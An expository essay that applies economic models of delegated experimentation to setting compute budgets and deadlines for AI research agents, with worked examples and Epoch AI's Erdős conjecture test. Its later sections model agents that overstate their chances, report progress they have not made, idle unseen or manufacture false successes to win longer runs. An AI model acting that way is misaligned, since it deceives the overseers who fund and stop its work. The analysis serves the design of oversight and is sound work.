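# Where models of delegated experimentation break down for AI research agents

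## Research agents and the model of delegated experimentation

In delegated experimentation, one party pays for a project of uncertain value and another, who knows more about its chances of success, carries it out. Economists call them the principal and the agent. Both want good projects to succeed, but the agent often wants to continue for longer than the principal does, so the principal has to decide how much freedom to allow and when to stop funding the project. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) derives the best rule for a principal who can set limits but cannot pay the agent for results. Its examples are innovation inside firms and research grants. The same decision now comes up with AI research agents, systems that plan, run and interpret experiments over hours or days with little human help.

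Epoch AI, an institute that measures progress in AI, had to make this decision in the summer of 2026, when it tested whether AI models could settle 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. An attempt ended when a checking program accepted the model's proof or disproof, or when the money or time ran out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, for $218 and $247. The other four models settled none, and every failed attempt used up its budget.

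Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether $300 was the right cap. Epoch AI retried the same conjectures with the same version of Astra, larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, and it solved three more, at costs between $363 and $1,384 per solution. However, 172 attempts on the conjectures that stayed open failed, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first round. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Some of the failed attempts were therefore on conjectures that some AI system could solve, though not necessarily the version of Astra being used.

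### What research agents do and how they get their budgets

People assign much of the work that research agents do in late 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses OpenAI's own measurements, puts its median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day at list prices, and the running time of all agents in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

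Outside the large companies, researchers have experimented with handing over more of the research process to agents. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let a coding agent choose its own question about a societal problem, do the study on a laptop and write the paper. All five reported runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers placed the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. Human scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and wrote down the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions.

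The agents do much better on a narrower skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested only how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results on machine-learning tasks, while a second AI system wrote all the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes current agents as working "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers", and the other results are compatible with that assessment.

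The people who run the agents limit their money, processor time, text output or elapsed time. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each agent $500 to spend on training and testing other models. Their platform checks every request against the balance, shows the agent how much is left, and stops any training run in progress when the money runs out. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, and 120 hours of elapsed time, and did not count the agent's own thinking against its budget. For a different set of open mathematical problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of one million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces) per run, with four runs per problem. Fujimura's agent had 12 hours to produce a draft, two hours to answer a review, and $20 for advice from another model. Agents in *EvalResearchBench*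 (2026) have a fixed deadline and separate budgets for deliberation and testing, so that long deliberation does not reduce the amount of testing they can do. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and let each agent end its own session.

Epoch AI applied the same $300 limit to every conjecture, regardless of its chances of success. Guo's model offers a way to examine what such a limit should depend on.

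### The model in words and symbols

Time runs continuously, and one unit of a resource becomes available in each unit of time. For an AI project the resource is computing. At every moment the agent puts a share π of the resource into a risky project and the remaining 1 − π into a safe use, which brings a known return of s per unit. The project is either good or bad, and neither party knows which. A good project produces successes at random moments, on average λ per unit of resource, and each success is worth h. A bad project never produces any, so one success proves that the project is good. Economists call such news conclusive.

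In Epoch AI's case, the project is an attempt on one conjecture, a success is a proof or disproof that passes the checker, and the safe use is whatever else the same money would have bought, such as routine programming. "Good" then means that this particular agent, with these tools, can find the answer at some workable rate. The results of repeated attempts fit this at least roughly. Astra disproved one conjecture in six attempts out of six, while 172 attempts on the unsolved ones settled none of them. Three conjectures were settled in some attempts but not others, as one would also expect of a good project with a low λ, since a run can end before the success arrives. One difference from the model is that a proof ends the project, whereas Guo's good project keeps yielding successes for as long as someone works on it, as a line of research might.

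The two parties may value the safe use and the successes differently, so each has its own s and its own h. What matters for their decisions is one number for each party, the benefit-cost ratio:

η = (λh − s) / s

The numerator is the net gain from putting a unit of resource into a project known to be good, and the denominator is what the party gives up by doing so. Guo assumes that λh is greater than s for both parties, so both would run a project forever if they knew it was good and drop it at once if they knew it was bad. They disagree only because they don't know which it is. In the main version of the model, the agent's ratio is higher than the principal's, which biases the agent toward continuing. Guo suggests several possible reasons for this difference: the principal's resources may be expensive, the project may be one of her many responsibilities, or a success may help the agent's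 career.

Suppose that $100 of computing earns $100 in routine use, and that a good project yields on average one success for every $200 spent. If the principal values a success at $600, then λh is $300 for each $100 spent, and η is 2. An agent that behaves as if a success were worth $1,000 has an η of 4. If only the immediate return counted, a party would stop once the probability that the project is good fell below 1/(1 + η), which is one in three for the principal and one in five for the agent. Both would continue at somewhat lower probabilities, because another try also brings information about whether to continue, but the agent would still stop later than the principal.

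With future returns discounted at a rate r, Guo can write each party's whole gain from a plan, compared with never touching the project, as

s × [θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀]

where θ is the starting probability that the project is good, w₁ is the discounted amount of resource (with r scaling it to lie between 0 and 1) that the plan would put into the project if it is good, and w₀ the amount if it is bad. The first term is the expected benefit from working on something good. The second is the expected waste on something bad. A plan may be as complicated as one likes, with pauses, partial effort and changes after each success, and for both parties these two amounts still sum it up.

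The agent knows θ, which Guo calls the agent's type. The principal knows only how likely each type is. Similarly, Epoch AI had Bloom's rough estimate that AI systems had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, but no figure for any single conjecture. Asking the agent for θ is not enough. A higher θ justifies a longer run, so an agent with a poor project and a bias toward continuing gains by overstating θ.

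The principal also cannot pay the agent to be honest, because the main model has no payments between the parties. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies the related problem in which a contract can reward the agent. In Guo's model, the principal can only restrict what the agent does with the resource. A company that runs an AI agent is in much the same position during the run, since it pays the agent no wage and controls it through caps, deadlines and permissions. The best restriction in Guo's model is a cutoff rule, under which the agent can use the resource freely until a calculated belief about the project falls to a set level, and must then stop.

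### How belief falls when nothing happens

That calculated belief rests on a simple piece of probability. Let the agent put everything into the project for t units, and let no success arrive. If the project is bad, this outcome was certain. If it is good, the outcome had probability e^(−λt). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then multiplies the odds that the project is good by exactly that factor:

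odds after t = [θ / (1 − θ)] × e^(−λt)

Written as a probability p that changes over time, the same statement is

dp/dt = −λπp(1 − p)

The belief p falls fastest when it is near one half, more slowly when it is close to 0 or 1, and not at all while the agent is not working on the project (π = 0). At the first success, p jumps to 1 and stays there.

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, call this a good-news model because the only news that can arrive is good, and its absence counts against the project. They contrast it with a bad-news model, in which a bad project occasionally causes a costly breakdown. In that model, belief in the project rises as long as nothing happens, and work continues until something breaks. A search for a proof fits the good-news model, while a trial run of a machine that might fail fits the bad-news model. A deadline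 for showing success would make little sense for such a trial.

At the earlier rate of one success per $200 on a good project, λ is 0.5 per $100. The table shows two agents over a run without any success. One starts with a 40% probability that its project is good, and the other with 80%.

| Spent without success | Agent that starts at 40% | Agent that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 80% |
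| $100 | 29% | 71% |
| $200 | 20% | 60% |
| $300 | 13% | 47% |
| $600 | 3% | 17% |

After spending $300 without success, the first agent should put the chance of a good project at 13%, while the second should still put it near one half. The second agent would have to spend about $658 without success to reach 13%. This $358 difference is the same at any stopping threshold, because the second agent starts with odds six times as high, and at this λ it takes $358 of failure to divide the odds by six. A principal who sees the same spending and lack of success from both agents cannot tell which one it is dealing with, so a single budget will be too large for the first or too small for the second.

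### The assumptions to test

Besides assuming no payments, Guo's model makes five other assumptions that matter for applying it to AI research agents. Each corresponds to something in how these agents work.

- Successes are public: the principal sees what the agent does with the resource and sees every success. With AI agents, word of a success may come from an independent checking program or from a paper that the agent wrote about its own work.
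- The principal can commit, which means that it fixes the rule at the start and keeps to it whatever happens. The counterpart is a spending cap in software, together with whatever power the person who set it has to raise it during the run.
- The principal knows the agent's bias, and the bias does not change. An AI agent's tendency to carry on or to stop comes out of its training and its instructions, which developers and users revise.
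- There is one agent. An operator can start several copies of the same AI model on one question, and some agents hand parts of their work to subagents that they start themselves.
- The agent's belief is private, so that the principal can only infer it from what the agent does or chooses to report. With an AI agent the principal may also be able to read the written reasoning and record the numerical activity inside the network.

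## How the optimal cutoff rule works

Under Guo's rule, an agent that has had no success may continue only until a set day. To see how that day is determined, suppose that a good project produces a success every ten days on average (λ = 0.1 a day) and that both parties discount future gains at 1% a day (r = 0.01). The benefit-cost ratio η is 1 for the principal and 2 for the agent. The agent's starting probability θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the principal considers every value in that range equally likely. The unit of time doesn't affect the results, so a "day" could also be an hour.

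### When each party wants to stop

With full control over the project, each party would follow the same kind of plan: work at full capacity for T days, give up if no success has arrived by then, and carry on for good if one has. On a bad project, this plan uses the resource for exactly T days. On a good project, it stops only if the first T days bring no success, which happens with probability e^(−λT). The two discounted amounts of resource in Guo's gain formula are therefore

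w₀ = 1 − e^(−rT) if the project is bad

w₁ = 1 − e^(−(λ + r)T) if the project is good

| Days before giving up | w₁ (good project) | w₀ (bad project) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Extending the cutoff from 10 to 20 days raises w₁ by 0.22, but extending it from 30 to 40 days raises it by only about 0.02, because a good project has a 95% chance of having produced a success by day 30. The waste on a bad project grows almost as fast between days 30 and 40 as between days 10 and 20.

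Each party weights w₁ by θη and w₀ by 1 − θ. It should stop when a further moment of work adds as much expected waste as expected benefit:

θη(λ + r)e^(−(λ + r)T) = (1 − θ)re^(−rT)

Solving for T gives the preferred stopping time:

T(θ) = (1/λ) ln[θ/(1 − θ) · η(λ + r)/r]

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the party does not want to start at all. Otherwise, putting T(θ) into the formula for how belief falls gives the probability at which the party stops, its cutoff belief:

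p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

The cutoff does not depend on the starting probability θ. A party that starts out more hopeful works for longer, but it gives up at the same belief as a less hopeful one with the same η. Economists call the choice between a known return and an uncertain one a bandit problem. *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) shows that a single player's cutoff is also independent of the starting belief for a wider class of random payoffs. *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes* (2014) credits Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) with the explicit solution for successes that arrive at random moments, as they do in Guo's model.

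In the example, the principal's cutoff belief is 1/12, or 8.3%, and the agent's is 1/23, or 4.3%. Both are far below the beliefs at which a day's work breaks even, which are one half for the principal and one third for the agent. The cutoffs are lower because a success would keep the project running forever. A day's work on a good project brings that day's net gain plus a roughly 10% chance of such a success, and at a discount rate of 1% a day, that chance is worth ten times the day's gain. Both parties therefore continue until the odds that the project is good fall to one eleventh of the odds at which they would stop if they considered only that day's gain.

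An agent that starts at 50% wants to run for 30.9 days without success, while the principal would want to stop after 24.0. Subtracting one stopping time from the other removes θ and r:

T_agent − T_principal = (1/λ) ln(η_agent / η_principal)

Here the difference is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 days, for every θ. It grows slowly with the bias, so an agent with ten times the principal's η would want 23 extra days. For given values of η, the difference is proportional to the time a success normally takes. If that is an hour, an agent with twice the principal's η would want less than an hour of extra work.

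### Why the principal cannot rely on reports

Suppose the principal asks the agent for θ and promises to let it run for as long as she would want at that θ. An agent at 40% would get 19.9 days by telling the truth, but it wants 26.9, which it can get by reporting 57%. Because the agent's η is twice the principal's, it gets the run length it wants by doubling the true odds in its report. An agent above two thirds would have to report more than the maximum of 80% to do this, so it reports 80%. If the principal halved the reported odds to correct for the exaggeration, the agent would quadruple the true odds instead.

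The principal's promise therefore works like a plain deadline. The agent can stop at any time up to day 37.8, when she would give up on a project that started at 80%. Asking for θ gains her nothing, and the deadline is far too late for most projects because it is effectively set for the most promising one.

Guo treats the principal's task as the choice of a menu. The menu contains a plan for every type, and no type may prefer a plan meant for another. In symbols, the plan for type θ must satisfy

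[θη_agent/(1 − θ)] w₁(θ) − w₀(θ) ≥ [θη_agent/(1 − θ)] w₁(θ′) − w₀(θ′)

for every other type θ′. The agent then has no reason to misreport. Among all menus that pass this test, the principal wants the one with the highest average gain for herself.

### Reducing every plan to two numbers

Besides deadlines, the principal could offer a menu that includes a run at half speed, a run with a pause in the middle, or a long run on condition that the agent cuts back after a success. Guo can compare all of these using only w₁ and w₀, because the gain from a unit of resource depends only on whether the project is good and, through discounting, on when the agent uses it.

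Not every pair of w₀ and w₁ is possible, because the agent has to spend resource on the project before it can learn whether the project is good. Plans that run at full capacity until a deadline waste the least on a bad project for any given w₁, and their pairs form a curved edge of the set of possible pairs. Plans in which the agent works until the first success and then cuts back form a straight edge. A bad project never produces a success, so all of these plans have a w₀ of 1. The most extreme of them abandons the project as soon as it proves to be good. Its w₁ is only 0.09 in the example, so it is close to the worst possible plan. Guo shows that choosing at random between plans of these two kinds can reproduce the pair of any other plan, so a search over all possible plans becomes a search over a two-dimensional region with one curved side and two straight ones.

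The inequality for the menu shows that bias and optimism affect the agent's choices in the same way, because those choices depend on η only through its product with the odds of θ. An agent with an η of 2 that starts with a belief of 46% chooses exactly as the principal would if she started at 63%. Someone who sees only when an agent stops cannot tell whether it was too optimistic or cared too much about success.

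### The cutoff type and the deadline

Economists had already solved a simpler problem in which the agent makes a single decision. In the version that Hörner and Skrzypacz describe, the agent observes a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The principal wants an action equal to that number, and the agent wants one that is higher by b. The best rule lets the agent choose any action up to 1 − b. If b is 0.1, the cap is 0.9. An agent that observes a number up to 0.8 chooses the action it prefers, which is 0.1 higher than the principal wants. An agent that observes a higher number chooses 0.9. The numbers above 0.8 average 0.9, so the cap equals the action the principal wants, on average, for the agents it restricts.

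Guo's cutoff rule has the same structure, with time in place of the action. Agents with θ up to θ*, the cutoff type, stop when they want to, and agents with a higher θ have to stop when the cutoff type would. The principal can implement this without any reports by announcing T_agent(θ*) as the deadline and leaving the agent alone until then. If a single success proves that the project is good, a success before the deadline removes it. If successes only raise the probability that the project is good, each one extends the deadline. Guo's example is Google Wave, a heavily funded communication tool that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had not reached the goal its executives had set.

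To find θ*, consider what changes if the principal moves the deadline by a day. Agents with a low θ have already stopped, so the change affects only those above θ*. The principal's gain from a given plan rises in a straight line with θ, which means that she can treat this whole group as if each member had the group's average θ. The deadline is right when it is the one that she would choose for that average, and it is also the one that the cutoff type would choose for itself. Setting the two stopping times equal gives

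odds(m*) / odds(θ*) = η_agent / η_principal

where m* is the average of all types above θ*, and the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p).

With θ spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the average above θ* is (θ* + 0.8)/2. Putting this into the equation with a ratio of 2 leads to

θ*² − 2.2θ* + 0.8 = 0

One solution is above 1, so it cannot be a probability. The other is θ* = 0.46, which gives m* = 0.63. As a check, the odds are 1.70 for m* and 0.85 for θ*, a ratio of 2. The deadline is 10 × ln(22 × 0.85), or 29.3 days. The table shows the results for different agents when no success arrives.

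| Agent's θ | Principal wants to stop on day | Agent wants to stop on day | Agent stops on day | Too long (+) or too short (−) for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 17.0 | +6.9 |
| 0.30 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | +6.9 |
| 0.40 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 | +6.9 |
| 0.46 | 22.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 | +6.9 |
| 0.50 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 29.3 | +5.3 |
| 0.60 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 29.3 | +1.3 |
| 0.63 | 29.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 0 |
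| 0.70 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 29.3 | −3.2 |
| 0.80 | 37.8 | 44.8 | 29.3 | −8.5 |

Every type below 0.63 (72% of types) runs for longer than the principal would like, and every type above it (28%) stops too soon. A later deadline would give more time to an agent at 80%, but it would also give more time to an agent at 50%, which would use all of it. An earlier deadline would reduce some of the waste on middling projects but stop the best ones even sooner.

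The freedom to stop early matters as much as the deadline. In this example, 43% of types would give up before day 29.3 if nothing happened, freeing the resource for the principal's other uses. Epoch AI's test on the Erdős conjectures had a cap but did not let models stop early, so a model with a low estimate of its chances could not return the rest of its $300.

The principal can also express the deadline as a calculated belief. She starts a counter at 46%, lowers it by Bayes' rule while the agent works without success, and stops the project when it reaches the agent's cutoff of 4.3%. Starting at 63% and stopping at her own cutoff of 8.3% gives the same deadline. The second version shows that she has no reason to regret the deadline when it arrives, because if she knew only that the agent's θ was at least 0.46, she would want to stop then anyway. It doesn't show whether a real principal would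 keep to the deadline.

A stronger bias lowers the cutoff type. If the agent's η is 3 instead of 2, θ* falls to 0.28 and the deadline to 25.6 days, and only 14% of types stop by choice. At an η of 4, the cutoff type reaches 0.2, the bottom of the range. Every agent without a success then stops after 24.0 days, the time the principal would choose if she knew only that the average θ is 50%. If the bias is stronger still, the agent's private knowledge is of no use to the principal, because she would lose more than she gains by letting the agent act on it.

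### How much the rule gains

We can use the gain formula to compare the cutoff rule with simpler arrangements, averaging over all values of θ in the example. Each figure is the principal's expected gain relative to never starting the project, as a share of the resource's return in safe use.

| Arrangement | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|
| One plan for every type, ending on day 24.0 without success | 35.8% |
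| No deadline | 36.1% |
| Cutoff rule | 36.2% |
| Principal knows θ and decides for herself | 36.8% |

The cutoff rule is the best she can do without knowing θ, but the gains from the four arrangements differ little. Even perfect knowledge of θ would add only about one percentage point to the gain from the single plan. Most of the value comes from good projects that succeed early, and all four arrangements let those continue. Near the best stopping time, stopping a few days earlier or later also changes the gain very little, because the extra benefit and the extra waste almost cancel.

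In this example, the rule removes about a fifth of the principal's loss with no deadline, and about two fifths of her loss from the single plan. The agent's η is only twice the principal's, which limits the harm the agent can do. With no deadline, an agent that valued success extremely highly could continue a bad project almost indefinitely, so a cap would be worth much more.

### When the cutoff rule is optimal

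Guo proves that no other menu does better if the following condition holds for every type up to θ*:

η_agent / (η_agent − η_principal) ≥ (3θ − 1) − [f′(θ)/f(θ)] θ(1 − θ)

Here f(θ) is the density of types, which measures how common agents with a starting probability near θ are, and f′(θ) is its slope. In the example f is flat, so the last term is zero. The left side is 2 and the right side is at most 0.38, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

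The condition fails when the density drops steeply somewhere below θ*. At a θ of 0.3 and with the same bias, the density can fall by about 10% for each additional percentage point of θ before the condition fails. A steep drop gives the principal a reason to remove some of the middle options. If she forbids the agent to stop between, say, day 16 and day 32, some agents that would have stopped in that gap will stop earlier, which she likes, and others will continue for longer, which she dislikes. She gains overall when the agents near the lower end of the gap greatly outnumber those near the upper end.

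For example, if the agent has only two possible types, 0.3 and 0.7, and everything else is as before, the principal would like the first to stop after 15.5 days and the second after 32.5. If she offers only these two budgets, each type chooses the one she wants it to. The 0.3 type would prefer 22.4 days, but it does slightly better with 15.5 than with 32.5. The 0.7 type takes 32.5 because it would like to run for even longer. The principal therefore gets the result she would have chosen if she had known θ, which she cannot achieve by setting a single deadline and letting the agent stop at any time before it.

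This case may be relevant to AI agents with coarse judgement. If an agent can tell only whether a problem looks routine or hard, its types form two clusters, and a choice between a small and a large budget may work better than one cap. But if the clusters are close together, the agent with the poorer project will take the larger budget.

### Which assumptions each part needs

Some parts of the result need much less than others, as the table shows.

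| Part of the result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Two numbers describe every plan | The project is either good or bad; both parties are risk-neutral and share the discount rate r |
| The agent's extra time is the same for every θ | One success proves the project good; both parties share λ and r |
| The cutoff type θ* | The distribution of types and the ratio of the two η's |
| The date of the deadline | θ*, λ, r and the agent's η |
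| Freedom before the deadline, none after it | The agent is biased toward continuing; the condition on the density holds; the principal makes no payments |
| The counter that measures belief | The principal sees all work and every success |

The cutoff type does not depend on λ or r once the two η's are fixed. A principal who misjudges how fast successes arrive may set the wrong deadline, but she can still correctly identify which agents it should bind. Reducing the discount rate from 1% to 0.1% a day, with both η's unchanged, leaves the cutoff θ* at 0.46 but moves the deadline from 29.3 to 51.5 days. In Guo's model a good project yields payoffs forever, so it is worth more when the parties discount the future less. A task that yields a payoff only once, such as proving a conjecture, needs a different formula for the deadline.

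The cutoff rule can be optimal even when a single success doesn't prove that the project is good. Guo extends both the optimality of the rule and the principal's willingness to keep to it to a broad class of random processes, including those in which a bad project occasionally produces a success. The extension still assumes that both parties see the same results. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) drops that assumption. Its agent starts out knowing no more than the principal, learns privately over time whether the project is profitable, and then reports to her. She has no public record from which to calculate a belief, so she has to design the reporting along with the decision.

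The principal must also see what the agent does with the resource. If the agent can be idle without her noticing, 20 days without success may mean that the project is bad or that nobody worked on it. Halac and colleagues include both hidden effort and private information about the agent's ability, and their principal uses payments to deal with them. A usage log records how much computing an AI agent consumed, but not necessarily whether that computing went into the project.

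Payments would change the rule even if the principal could see everything. In an extension of the model, Guo allows her to pay the agent but not to charge it for failure. Each menu item then pairs a plan with payments, and the best stopping times differ from those under the cutoff rule. The rule also depends on the direction of the agent's bias. In Hörner and Skrzypacz's single-decision example, an agent that wants to act too early faces a minimum instead of a cap, so agents with low numbers have to go higher than they would like.

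The distribution of types may be the hardest input to supply for a new AI agent. A company that has just acquired a model has little record of how often the model's projects are promising, and it cannot calculate θ* without the distribution. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the single-decision problem for a principal who does not know how likely the different circumstances are. She chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, where loss is the squared distance between the agent's action and the one she would have wanted.

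If the principal has to fix the set of permitted actions in advance, she does best by letting the agent choose any action when its bias is at most half the range, and by giving it no choice when the bias is larger. She can improve on this by drawing the permitted set at random. At a bias of one half, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. He and colleagues give an example in which the principal imposes the action 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise lets the agent choose between 0.5 and 1, which lowers the worst-case loss to 0.19. Their best rule lowers it to about 0.17.

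The best rule always permits one low default action, here about 0.41. It never permits actions just above the default, and it permits higher ones only within randomly drawn limits. Applied to computing budgets, this would mean a standard budget for every run, no slightly larger budgets, and an uncertain chance of a much larger one. An agent with an ordinary project would keep the standard budget because the next size up is more than it wants. However, the agent in He and colleagues' model makes one choice and learns nothing afterwards, so the result may not carry over to a research run that produces evidence as it goes. The result does show that Guo's simpler rule, free choice up to a single cap, depends on the principal knowing what kinds of project to expect.

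## When progress is ambiguous or reported by the agent

In the simplest version of Guo's model, success is public and conclusive. A proof that passes a checking program comes close to this, but most research results do not. A new training method may beat the old one by luck, the agent may be the only one who knows how far a project has progressed, and an agent that tries enough analyses can usually find one that looks like a success. The cutoff rule can still work when results may be lucky if the principal changes how she calculates the deadline. Private progress and manufactured successes are more serious problems because they leave her without a reliable record for calculating her beliefs.

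### When a success is only partial evidence

Suppose that a good project produces successes at a rate λ₁ and a bad project produces false ones at a lower rate λ₀. Each success multiplies the odds that the project is good by λ₁/λ₀, and t days of work without one multiply them by e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t). In logarithms, the two effects simply add up:

ln(odds now) = ln(starting odds) + n ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)t

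Here n is the number of successes so far and t is the number of days worked. The deadline is the day on which this total will reach the agent's cutoff if no more successes arrive. One more success therefore makes the deadline later by

ln(λ₁/λ₀) / (λ₁ − λ₀)

In the earlier example, a good project had a success every ten days on average (λ₁ = 0.1). If a bad project has a false success every 50 days on average (λ₀ = 0.02), each success extends the deadline by ln 5 / 0.08, or 20.1 days. The extension doesn't depend on when the success occurs or how many came before it, so the principal can announce it in advance.

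The first deadline also needs a new calculation. In Guo's extension of the model, a success is worth as much on a bad project as on a good one, and bad projects simply have fewer of them. That would suit a weak product that makes an occasional sale. A false research result is normally worth nothing, so let only good projects have value and keep the benefit-cost ratios at 1 for the principal and 2 for the agent. The cutoff belief becomes

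p* = μ / (μ + (1 + μ)η)

where μ is the positive solution of

r + λ₀ − μ(λ₁ − λ₀) = λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^μ

When λ₀ is zero, μ equals r/λ₁ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the example, μ is 0.191, which raises the agent's cutoff from 4.3% to 7.4%. The cutoff type remains at 46%. The first deadline barely changes, from 29.3 to 29.5 days, because the agent gives up at a higher belief but its belief takes longer to fall.

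Without a success, the principal's counter falls from 46% to 25% by day 12. A success on that day raises it to 62% and moves the deadline to day 49.6, but a conclusive success would remove the deadline.

The table shows how the rule changes as false successes become more common. The last two columns describe an agent that uses all the time it gets.

| False successes on a bad project | First deadline | Extension per success | Bad projects with a false success within 30 days | Average run on a bad project | Good projects that the rule eventually stops |
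|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 days | Unlimited | 0% | 29 days | 5% |
| One per 200 days | 29.0 days | 31.5 days | 14% | 34 days | 6% |
| One per 50 days | 29.5 days | 20.1 days | 45% | 49 days | 9% |
| One per 20 days | 33.0 days | 13.9 days | 78% | 107 days | 19% |

With one false success per 50 days, the sliding deadline still eventually stops every bad project. A principal who thinks successes are conclusive would put no time limit on the 45% of bad projects that have a false success within 30 days. An agent that interprets the evidence correctly would eventually stop by itself, but if the agent also takes its first success as proof, those projects will never stop. In discounted terms, a bad project would then use 58% of the resource on average, compared with 36% under the sliding deadline.

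The agent may also value false successes more than the principal does. With an η of 2, the agent values a success at 30 times what it gives up in a day. If it values false successes just as highly, a day on a bad project brings it 0.6 times what it gives up, so its net loss is 0.4 instead of 1. Its η rises to 5, while the η of a principal who values only real results stays at 1. The ratio between them is then 5, above the 4 at which the agent's private knowledge stops being useful in the example, so the principal would do better to impose the same rule on every type.

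### Progress that only the agent can see

Research projects often pass through stages that have no value until the project is complete. For example, an agent may have found the key step of an argument without being able to show that the rest will follow. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and it cannot prove that the breakthrough happened. The principal and the agent both see the second, which completes the project. The agent can also secretly divert money to its own use, which slows the work.

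A single deadline would work badly here. If the agent still lacked the first breakthrough near the deadline, it would have little hope of making both in time and would start diverting the money. The principal cannot prevent this by threatening to fire an agent that reports no progress, because the agent would then report progress even if it had made none.

In Green and Taylor's solution, the agent does not have to report anything before a soft deadline. If it reports the first breakthrough at the deadline, it gets a short, fixed time to complete the project. If it reports no progress, it goes on probation, and the principal ends the project at random, at a constant rate, until the agent reports a breakthrough. A report during probation gives the agent the same amount of time to finish.

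An agent that falsely claims the first breakthrough has to make two breakthroughs in the time meant for one. An agent that has made the first breakthrough does not want to hide it, because the project could be ended at random at any moment during probation. The principal can set this random ending by secretly drawing a date in advance. She can even gain by making reports a little laborious, for instance by requiring paperwork.

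This solution relies on paying the agent a reward for completing the project. The principal chooses the size of the reward but cannot charge the agent for failure. Green and Taylor also assume that everyone knows the project is good, so the threat to stop it only motivates the agent. In Guo's model, stopping saves resources that the project would probably waste. A company could still borrow the idea of answering a claim of partial progress with a short deadline for delivering something others can check. The right deadline would depend on what the agent loses by missing it, which is hard to know without a payment.

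Escobar and Zhang's model has no payments, and the value of the project is uncertain. The principal decides when, if ever, to make an irreversible investment, and the agent wants her to invest sooner than she would like. For example, an AI agent might test a training method on small models while a company considers using it in a large, expensive training run. At a random time, the agent privately learns whether the project is good or bad. If a report of good news led to immediate investment, the agent would report good news on the first day.

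The principal therefore waits before investing after a good report, and the wait is shorter for later reports. In Escobar and Zhang's illustration, good news reported today leads to investment in five days, while good news reported tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after that. An agent without a signal could lie today, but learning for another day before reporting good news would postpone the investment by only half a day, and the agent might discover in that time that the project is bad and avoid a loss.

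Encouraging the agent to learn for longer requires longer waits from the beginning, so the principal may prefer to set a date on which she will invest even if the agent has reported no signal. In Guo's model, a public success leads immediately to full use of the project, whereas Escobar and Zhang's principal has to wait even when both parties know that the investment is right.

The conflict between the principal and the agent fades as the agent keeps learning without a signal. Suppose the project initially has a 50% chance of being good, a good project reveals itself after ten days on average and a bad one after 50, and both parties discount the future at 1% a day. If the agent values a good investment at 22 times the loss from a bad one, it wants to invest at once. After 8.7 days without a signal, Escobar and Zhang's formula implies that it would rather wait for good news, as the principal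 does. But a delay can keep the agent honest only if the agent cares when the investment happens. It is unclear whether an AI agent cares about this if its session ends when it submits its report.

The principal needs these arrangements mainly because she cannot verify the agent's report, and less because the agent sees the result first. In their slides *Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu note that the results of their model with payments also hold when only the agent sees a success, provided the agent can disclose it in a form that can be verified. A formal proof meets this condition, because anyone with the checking program can confirm it as soon as the agent shares it.

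### Successes that the agent can manufacture

With the sliding deadline, λ₀ is assumed to be a property of the project, but the agent may be able to raise it. In *The Importance of Being Honest*, Klein (2011) considers an agent that can investigate a hypothesis properly, do nothing, or use a known method to produce fake successes. Proper investigation never yields a success if the hypothesis is false. The possibility of faking does not harm the principal if proper investigation of a true hypothesis yields successes faster than faking does. If faking is faster, she cannot get the agent to investigate honestly.

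The published version, *The importance of being honest* (Klein 2016), adds that the principal should commit to rewarding later successes, even though she cares only about the first. An agent that has had an honest success is more optimistic about having another, so the promise of a later reward is worth more to it.

Research agents are likely to be on the wrong side of this condition for many tasks, because they can often try another analysis in minutes while a real discovery takes days. For example, if the agent runs one test every two and a half days and each test has a 5% chance of showing a false success, the false-success rate is the 0.02 a day used above. A good project's rate of 0.1 a day then consists of 0.08 real successes and 0.02 false ones.

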